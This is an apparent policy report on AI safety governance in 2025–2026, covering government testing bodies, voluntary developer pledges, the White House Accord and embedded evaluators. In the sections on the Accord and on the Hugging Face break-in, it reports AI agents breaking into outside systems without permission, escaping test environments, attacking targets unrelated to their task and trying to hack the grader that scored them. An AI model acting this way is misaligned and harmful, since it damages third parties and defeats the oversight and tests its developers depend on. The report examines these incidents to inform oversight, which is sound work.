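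The government said Hogarth had agreed to give up his personal stakes in companies building foundation models, the general-purpose models the team would study. This went further than a waiver, because he would no longer gain if the team favoured Anthropic. He remained a partner at a venture capital firm, so he still had an interest in the wider AI industry.

In a progress report that September, Hogarth wrote that the department had employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. He recruited in several ways:

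- Academics joined, including Yarin Gal of Oxford, who became research director.
- Specialist organisations such as Trail of Bits did some of the testing under contract.
- Researchers left companies and non-profit groups to work for the government full time.
- An advisory board brought in Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

Hogarth measured progress by adding up the researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total reached 50 years in September and 150 by the end of October. It doesn't measure the quality of their work, but it shows how quickly a government can hire specialists when the prime minister wants it to. Hogarth reported directly to Rishi Sunak, which helped him avoid the usual delays and gave researchers reason to believe someone would read their results.

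The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and Hogarth stayed on as chairman. This made the temporary project a permanent part of the technology ministry. The institute has since survived a change of government.

### Who controls the American testing centre?

CAISSI, the American counterpart, also belongs to a ministry, the Commerce Department. During 2026 the White House took more control over it:

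- **April.** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the centre jointly, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information.
- **June.** Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The White House also had it remove the announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Hindustan Times reported.
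- **August.** Members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.
- **October.** The administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.
- **November.** The Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

The November report relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The October account cites a White House official and describes much the same change, so the story is probably true in outline. "Informally" could mean that officials brief the White House each week, or that they need its approval before telling a company that its model is dangerous.

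The White House official cited in October attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That is plausible, since the national cyber director would need to know the same day if the centre found a model that could break into banks.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, worries that the administration is treating model safety as a matter of national security, to be handled in secret. He argues that this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. For example, a cyber official might reasonably put a model's hacking ability first and spend little time on a chatbot that gives teenagers bad medical advice.

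The end of publication is stronger evidence of lost independence than the change in reporting lines. Britain's institute is part of a ministry too, but it publishes research that outsiders can check. Before June, a scientist could compare the American centre's findings with a developer's own claims and ask about any difference. Now outsiders could not tell if a finding had been weakened, because they would not see it. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals. The centre could still publish its methods, the number of models it tested and a summary without the dangerous details.

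Developers did not all welcome these changes. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had talked to the administration about preserving the centre's power, and later asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. Some of the pressure to limit testing came from inside the White House, where Sacks and other advisers had warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, whoever ran it. OpenAI may have wanted rigorous tests, or it may have preferred examiners it already knew to security officials who could delay a launch.

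Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what the government's testers are for if companies also hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a developer can limit a hired evaluator's access or end the contract. Developers also give CAISI access voluntarily, but they don't pay its staff.

### Moving between government and companies

Many people who understand frontier AI will work for both governments and AI developers during their careers. The British taskforce hired Jade Leung from OpenAI in 2023. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left it in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. Sunak became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, fifteen months after leaving office, and said he would give the money to charity. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, joined OpenAI two months later.

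Moves between AI companies and government spread useful knowledge. A researcher from OpenAI knows which safeguards are hard to build, and a former government tester can explain to a company why its evidence wasn't convincing. But officials may go easy on a company they hope to join. US law bars many senior officials from lobbying their old agency for at least a year after they leave, and permanently bars former employees from representing a company in a specific case they handled. The law doesn't stop them from taking a job at the company and advising colleagues privately.

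Good figures on movement between government and AI developers are scarce. In 2016 the Google Transparency Project counted roughly 250 people who had moved between Google and government during Obama's presidency. Oracle, which was fighting Google in court, helped to pay for the project, and the count covers all of Google's business and predates today's frontier models. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) follows people from a single administration. Neither source can show whether movement between government and AI developers is increasing, which would require a count of all senior staff over several years, including those who never moved. Research into regulatory capture is more useful for judging whether such moves change policy.

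### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump put officials rather than technologists in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group he announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former financial regulator, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

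None of the four is an AI researcher, so the group needs technical advice from elsewhere. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). At its first meeting, on 15 October, it chose to concentrate on cybersecurity, biological risks, and control over models. It also decided to ask the president's science council for a report on the risks of AI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

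That gives Zuckerberg, Huang and Brin a part in judging the dangers of a technology that their companies build or supply. Meta, Nvidia and Google have also signed the White House Accord, so if the three men reported that voluntary controls were inadequate, they would be criticising their own companies' promises. The conflict law probably doesn't stop them from taking part, because a general report on risk is not a contract or a rule. The council could reduce the problem by asking independent researchers to write the technical chapters and by publishing any disagreements.

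Trump's announcement listed groups for the Force to consult. The White House account of the first meeting adds civil liberties advocates and law enforcement agencies to the list and leaves out religious organisations. Neither list gives any group a vote or a right to see drafts. If the Force consists entirely of federal officials, the advisory committee act doesn't apply to it, and nobody outside the government can insist on open meetings.

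The Force also plans a system for companies to warn the government about break-ins, jailbreaks and other problems with their models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning to developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The officials discussed no new laws at the meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that didn't report a problem. They plan a committee to coordinate the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies. These agencies could use existing laws against a company that misled its customers.

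Clayton has said the Super Intelligence Force will look at existing law and consider what Congress could do. He pointed to finance, where regulators and banks together worked out ways to measure risk, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. But bank regulators could inspect banks and punish them for understating a risk. Trump's announcement gave the Force no such powers over AI developers.

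Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is therefore due in February 2027, whether the 120 days began with the announcement or the first meeting. Under the order that created it, the science council ends in late January unless Trump extends it, so it may have less time to finish its own work.

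## What do developers promise governments, and do they keep the promises?

Since 2023, AI companies have promised governments that they will test their models for dangers, guard them against theft, publish safety policies and hire outside auditors. The largest developers have kept a good share of the promises that outsiders can check. Many other promises are too vague to check, or depend on facts that only the company knows.

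### What makes a promise checkable

Outsiders can check a voluntary commitment more easily if it has five features:

- **A named act.** A company either hires an outside auditor or it doesn't. Nobody can say when a company has finished "taking safety seriously".
- **A date.** Without a deadline, a company that has done nothing can answer that it is still working on it.
- **A public record.** People outside the company need to see what it did.
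- **An outside checker.** A published policy shows what managers intend, but only someone with access can find out whether the staff follow it.
- **A consequence.** A company that breaks its word should lose something, such as money, a contract or its good name.

| Pledge | Named act | Date | Public record | Outside checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Some, such as testing for listed risks; others are as vague as "protecting children" | None | Only for reports on models | None | None |
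| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety policy | February 2025 | The policy itself | None | None |
| Reviews under the order of June 2026 | Give the government a model to examine | Before release | None | Government testers | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Set up four layers of controls and audits | None at first; officials and companies added dates in December | An announcement about controls, but no duty to publish audits | An auditor that the company hires | None |
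| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Give outsiders the access of an employee | None | The evaluators' reports, with some limits | The evaluators | Bad publicity |

None of these pledges carries a legal penalty. Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but an EU law backs the code.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. Officials then worked out eight commitments with those four companies and Amazon, Inflection and Meta. President Biden announced them on 21 July. The talks were private, so outsiders can't tell which promises the companies weakened or refused. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the commitments in September, and Apple in July 2024.

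The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than each company's own best. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until laws covered the same issues.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect employees who might steal a model. A company got a point if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team then settled the rest. Much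 of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using both staff and outsiders | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Protect unreleased models from theft | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Mark sound and images made by AI | 92% |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and their safety tests | 64% |
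| Study risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest problems, and teach people about it | 35% |

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%.

The overall average is a poor guide to frontier developers because some signatories hardly build models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments write separate commitments for companies that do different work. For instance, a company that only builds products on other firms' models has no model of its own to protect from theft.

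Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model with its safeguards removed. The study gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because Palantir's score is 0% in the text and 100% in the table of results. The commitment ranks last with either average. Meta's score of 0% is less worrying because Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time and had fewer weights to protect.

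Companies did best at what they had commercial reasons to do anyway. All 16 described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Some points were easy to earn. Every company got one for taking part in an information-sharing forum, because all of them had joined a consortium run by the US government's safety institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government information they hadn't made public. The 92% average for marking sound and images includes companies that make neither, though the eight that do still averaged 84%.

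A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment to report on their models, the companies had not agreed to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show that the pledge changed what the companies did.

An earlier check by MIT Technology Review relied on the companies' own answers. The magazine questioned the first seven signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, the magazine found some progress on cybersecurity and insider threats, the area where Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence. Both findings could be right if the companies had improved their security but published little about it, in which case a researcher's result depends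 on whether they accept the companies' word.

After Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises to Biden. Only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, but both were among the four highest scorers in the study, so a refusal to comment is weak evidence of what a company does. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the commitments.

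### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of the Seoul summit, so they must have agreed on the text with the companies beforehand. The 16 original signatories came from more countries than the White House group and included Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

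Each company promised to publish a safety policy before the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, the company had to set risk thresholds, explain how it would keep its models below them, and describe what part outsiders would play in checking. The companies also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

The first promise was easy to check because it had a deadline. Ten months after that deadline, METR counted twelve published policies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none. That record is better than the one for most of the White House commitments, but the count covers only whether a policy exists.

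The promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to check. Suppose a company's policy is to hold back any model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The company sets that threshold, designs the test and decides whether a model has crossed it. It can also rewrite the policy. If the company never announces that a model has crossed the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether its models were safe, the test missed the danger or managers ignored the result.

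### Voluntary reviews before release

Governments can check some of this themselves if developers give them a model before its release. Biden's executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. PPC Land (2026) reported that Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that brought reviews back as a voluntary scheme. Developers can submit "covered frontier models" to the government before releasing them.

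Concern about AI and cyberattacks seems to have prompted the change. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes an order meant to reduce burdensome regulation and strengthen government and business computer systems against attack. At the time, Anthropic was allowing only selected partners to use its Mythos model, although it had just added 150 more organisations.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order, according to Fortune (2026). They had little to object to, since a developer can decline a review. But the scheme may be less voluntary in practice, because that month's ban on foreign users of Anthropic's newest models showed other developers what the administration could do if a model worried it.

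An outside body, CAISI, does the reviews, but it has stopped publishing its assessments. A bank that buys a model therefore can't look up whether the government examined it or what the testers found.

### The White House Accord

Trump turned to the companies' own checks on 29 September 2026, when he met a large group of technology executives at the White House. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

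Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended but did not sign. The missing signatures matter because both companies train their own models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Both also signed the 2023 commitments and scored above average on them.

The Accord is about a page long. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

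1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, during training and afterwards. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the words quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
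3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that the company acts on them.

For example, an AI agent might try to reach the internet from a sealed test environment. A monitor in the first layer should catch it. The internal team would check that the monitor catches other agents too, and the external auditor might have its own agent try to escape. If that agent got out, the board committee would hear about it and could make the managers repair the environment before they resumed testing.

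In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connects the accord's wording on hacking to incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments.

The Accord goes further than the 2023 pledge by including an external auditor and a board committee. But its four layers leave out publishing safety tests and protecting model weights from theft, which companies did worst on in the earlier study. The auditor also reports to the company's own directors. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so the independent committee would consist of people he can replace.

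Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. The Associated Press pointed out that some of the companies were already doing part of what it covers. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, in addition to the standards body that three of them were already planning.

### The dates set on 3 December

The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met members of Trump's AI task force on 3 December. According to CNA, the White House announced two:

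- **By 31 December 2026** the companies will form the internal team and hire the external auditor. They will also announce how they intend to put the internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027** they will have minimum standards for those controls. They "will aim" for the board committee to meet by the same day to review whether the company is complying.

Because the promises have dates, anyone can check on 1 January for the announcement about controls and notice if a company has done nothing. The other steps are harder to check because the companies didn't promise to name their auditors or publish their standards.

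It is too early to judge whether the controls work. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month at most before the board committee is due to meet. The committee could meet on the day the standards come into force, when there would be little compliance to review. The first meetings can show that each company has a team, an auditor and a set of rules. Evidence that these prevent accidents would have to come later, for example if an auditor found a serious flaw and the company delayed a model to fix it.

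### Who chooses the auditor?

Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the Accord has no common auditor or single testing method. A company could keep its promise whether its auditor spent months trying to make agents escape or only read the safety policy and interviewed a few managers.

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, makes a related objection in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). She argues that the Accord leaves open who is qualified to make an assessment, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped to design the controls it is judging, or might agree to examine so little that customers overestimate what a favourable report shows. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and an independent review of the auditors' work.

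Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably gain from rules that required them. Desai's examples are still sound, because they don't depend on who does the work. Accreditation could disadvantage the non-profit groups that know most about how models misbehave, since many are small and have never worked as formal auditors. Desai accepts that the work needs both technical evaluators and professional auditors.

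Companies choose and pay their own auditors in finance too. After the accounting scandal at Enron, an energy company, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies and to punish those that do poor work. Under the Accord, nobody inspects the evaluators. An evaluator that depends on one developer for most of its income would find it hard to publish a damaging report, and could not tell the developer that a regulator requires it to be strict.

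Other critics want the government to intervene. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents.

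### The case for pledges

Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan defended the Accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including to invent better safety measures. Companies can also make pledges quickly. They signed the Accord about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, while Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same ideas.

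Lawmakers can also learn from a pledge before they copy it into law. If six companies hire auditors on different terms, Congress can see which terms produced useful findings. The Accord leaves that possibility open.

But law isn't always so slow. Crowell & Moring noted in October that Illinois had already passed a requirement for safety audits, and that California had new laws on how to approve AI auditors. A pledge can also give politicians a reason to wait. The companies said in 2023 that their commitments would last until regulation replaced them, and three years later Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier models. The pledge may not have caused the delay, since Congress had many other reasons not to act. But a temporary pledge can last a long time, so it needs dates and outside checks as much as a permanent one.

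### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Amodei promised in September to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly said that OpenAI would do the same. Unlike external auditors, who visit from time to time, embedded evaluators have continuing access inside the company. Each company chooses its own evaluators without government input.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic itself pays for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, several evaluators opposed embedding anyone who does a lot of other business with the company under review, as Accenture does. A critical report could cost Accenture far more in lost business than it earns from the evaluation.

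On 15 October Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with METR, a non-profit. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged documents and details of how the models are built remain off limits.

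METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. This is a useful protection because it lets readers know that something is missing and whether METR objected.

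Anthropic gives its evaluators three levels of access, and METR is the only organisation at the highest level. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also have legal authority, so a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR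 is there at Anthropic's invitation.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research** will place six people in the company for four months. They will look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions, and test whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for success.
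- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of the four organisations is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

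OpenAI presents the agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. That is plausible, because the Accord requires only an independent assessment of the controls. Altman's pledge to match Anthropic was stronger, so OpenAI can satisfy the Accord with these agreements and still break his pledge.

METR's work at both companies allows a fairly direct comparison. Its staff can follow a question from one team to another at Anthropic, while at OpenAI they begin with a single training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR proposed.

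The rules on publication differ too. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, and no document records it, OpenAI can keep that out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined. Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

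Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), apparently a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the three shared, but the firings could make other employees more cautious either way.

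OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. If it goes ahead on those terms, the first agreements will look more like a cautious start than a retreat from Altman's pledge.

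## What can AI developers tell a government that others cannot?

Evaluators who work inside a company still depend on its staff to tell them where to look, because the staff usually see a problem first. That is the best argument for including AI developers when a government makes policy. They can supply four kinds of information that officials can't easily get from anyone else:

- **How unreleased models behave.** Developers often use a new model internally before they sell it. If it starts to hide its mistakes, their own staff are the only people in a position to notice.
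- **Training plans.** Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November 2026 to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A satellite picture can show officials a data centre, but not when a training run begins.
- **Internal incidents.** A company's records can show what an AI agent was supposed to do and what it did instead.
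- **Whether a proposed rule would work.** Engineers can see where a rule would be impossible to follow or easy to get round.

A good example of the last kind is the 60- to 90-day wait that Dario Amodei wants Congress to impose before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. A law would have to specify whether engineers could go on using an older Claude, and whether repairing a security flaw counts as building the next model. Anthropic now imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work, so its engineers can tell Congress what difficulties such a rule creates.

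### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026. It didn't work out that the agents were probably its own until 20 July, after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. So for nine days after the attack began, even OpenAI couldn't have told officials where it came from.

Hugging Face could find out on its own that AI agents had broken in, but only OpenAI had records of the agents' test and instructions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive stresses details that came from inside OpenAI: the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

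Those details matter for policy. Officials would have wanted the police to act if criminals had sent the agents, but the agents came from a developer's own test, so officials need to ask how well developers isolate such tests.

METR also needed help from inside OpenAI for its independent investigation, which it published on 26 August, six weeks after the attack. Its technical contact there was Tomek Korbak, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter he wrote with Wang and Balesni after OpenAI fired the three of them in October.

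Anthropic's own incidents took longer to come out. On 30 July, at least three months after the earliest case, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei later attributed the incidents partly to faulty training environments, which Anthropic had not filtered out properly. Outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering this cause.

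Amodei supports a legal duty to report serious incidents, which would shorten the delay between a company discovering an incident and announcing it. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so officials also need reports from victims.

### What do companies send to regulators?

Companies can also put what they know in writing. When a US agency proposes a rule, it must normally invite public comments and consider them. Some scholars worry that businesses use this process to bury regulators in technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of that in comments on AI.

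The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. They removed copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, leaving 2,664. They used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against about a hundred documents they had labelled by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

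| Commenter | All sources, compared with businesses | Research articles, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as businesses did, so some companies may leave legal arguments to their associations.

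All types of organisation commonly cited their own work. Just 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the study made 55% of these citations, and the 38 included more civil society groups (13) than businesses (10). Universities cited their own research more than businesses did (40% of the works they cited, against 16%), although the authors say in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

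Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments alone show little sign that businesses overwhelm regulators with information. They call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen a regulator's choices, and businesses "issue advocates", who argue for a particular choice. The data don't fully support these labels, because the researchers counted citations without examining how commenters used them. A group could cite thirty papers that all support the same policy. The study also can't show whether any of the evidence changed a regulator's mind.

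The study is even less informative about frontier developers. It groups them with every other business that sent a comment, and a safety report on OpenAI's own site could count as a website. More importantly, a citation points to something a regulator could usually have found without the company's help, so the study misses test results that a developer has never published. It is good evidence that businesses bring regulators less published evidence than universities do, but it can't measure the private information that makes developers useful.

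### What has Amodei asked for?

Developers also propose rules. Amodei published three essays on policy in 2026, each with more demanding proposals for his industry. Anthropic released a framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with the first essay in June. It called for government to have the power to stop or discourage the release of models that could well cause a catastrophe, but warned against making that power too broad.

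The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came out on 12 September. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He said he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. Studying alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

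On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. La Nación and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, summarise them in much the same way:

1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test and audit models. The government can block the release, training or internal use of a model with unacceptable risks.
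3. Every frontier developer accepts embedded evaluators.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor. An agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators can hold back a model above a set level of capability until its safeguards are good enough.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from growing out of control. He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

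### What has OpenAI asked for?

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay hours after Amodei's. They called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in The Business Times' *Beyond our control*). They argued that people might not be able to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the proposed limits as flexible.

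Lawmakers would find Altman and Brockman's idea of limiting how capable AI becomes harder to turn into a rule than Amodei's idea of limiting how fast it improves. An inspector can check whether 90 days have passed, but would need an agreed way to measure how far a system has surpassed people. OpenAI's researchers could help most by proposing a measure that other scientists can test.

OpenAI has also taken positions on two plans in Congress, according to Asianet Newsable, which relays a Bloomberg report from September:

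- **It supports** a national framework for AI proposed by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, both members of the House of Representatives. Congress was still discussing it in mid-September.
- **It is open to** a Senate plan from the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The plan would require safeguards for advanced models and give the federal government a role in testing. The senators were still negotiating it.

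Congress had passed neither by early December, so both face the same January deadline as the Banks-Schiff bill.

In June, Altman went to Washington to argue against requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). He asked for more money for government testing instead. Amodei was about to ask for the government to have the power to block models, so OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed on whether testers should be able to stop a release.

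OpenAI seems to have moved since then. On 4 November its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for enforceable standards and for ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems, according to Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*. A power to shut down dangerous systems is still weaker than a requirement to get approval for every new system.

### Are companies that ask for limits sincere?

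A company that asks for limits on its own business may not mean what it says, because those limits could hurt its competitors more. David Sacks took this view of Amodei's proposals, arguing that large companies can easily absorb fixed costs that would hurt small ones. Brivael Le Pogam, whose start-up Argil makes AI video, told readers that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let those companies keep others out. China's Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw an attempt to hold back Chinese developers through "regulatory monopolies".

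Amodei's defenders can answer that the same rules would cost Anthropic money too. Both sides are partly right, because his proposals have different costs:

| Proposal | Cost to Anthropic | Who else would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and audits | Small compared with its income | Newer frontier developers, which have less income to pay for them |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | Slower work on its next model | Every frontier developer |
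| Government power to block a model | Possibly all the income from that model | Every frontier developer |
| Tighter rules on exporting AI chips | Little, since it doesn't sell chips | Nvidia and Chinese developers |

Sacks's argument is strongest against the audits, but even there it applies mainly to companies trying to reach the frontier. Le Pogam describes the rules as aimed only at frontier developers, so his own start-up would probably be exempt.

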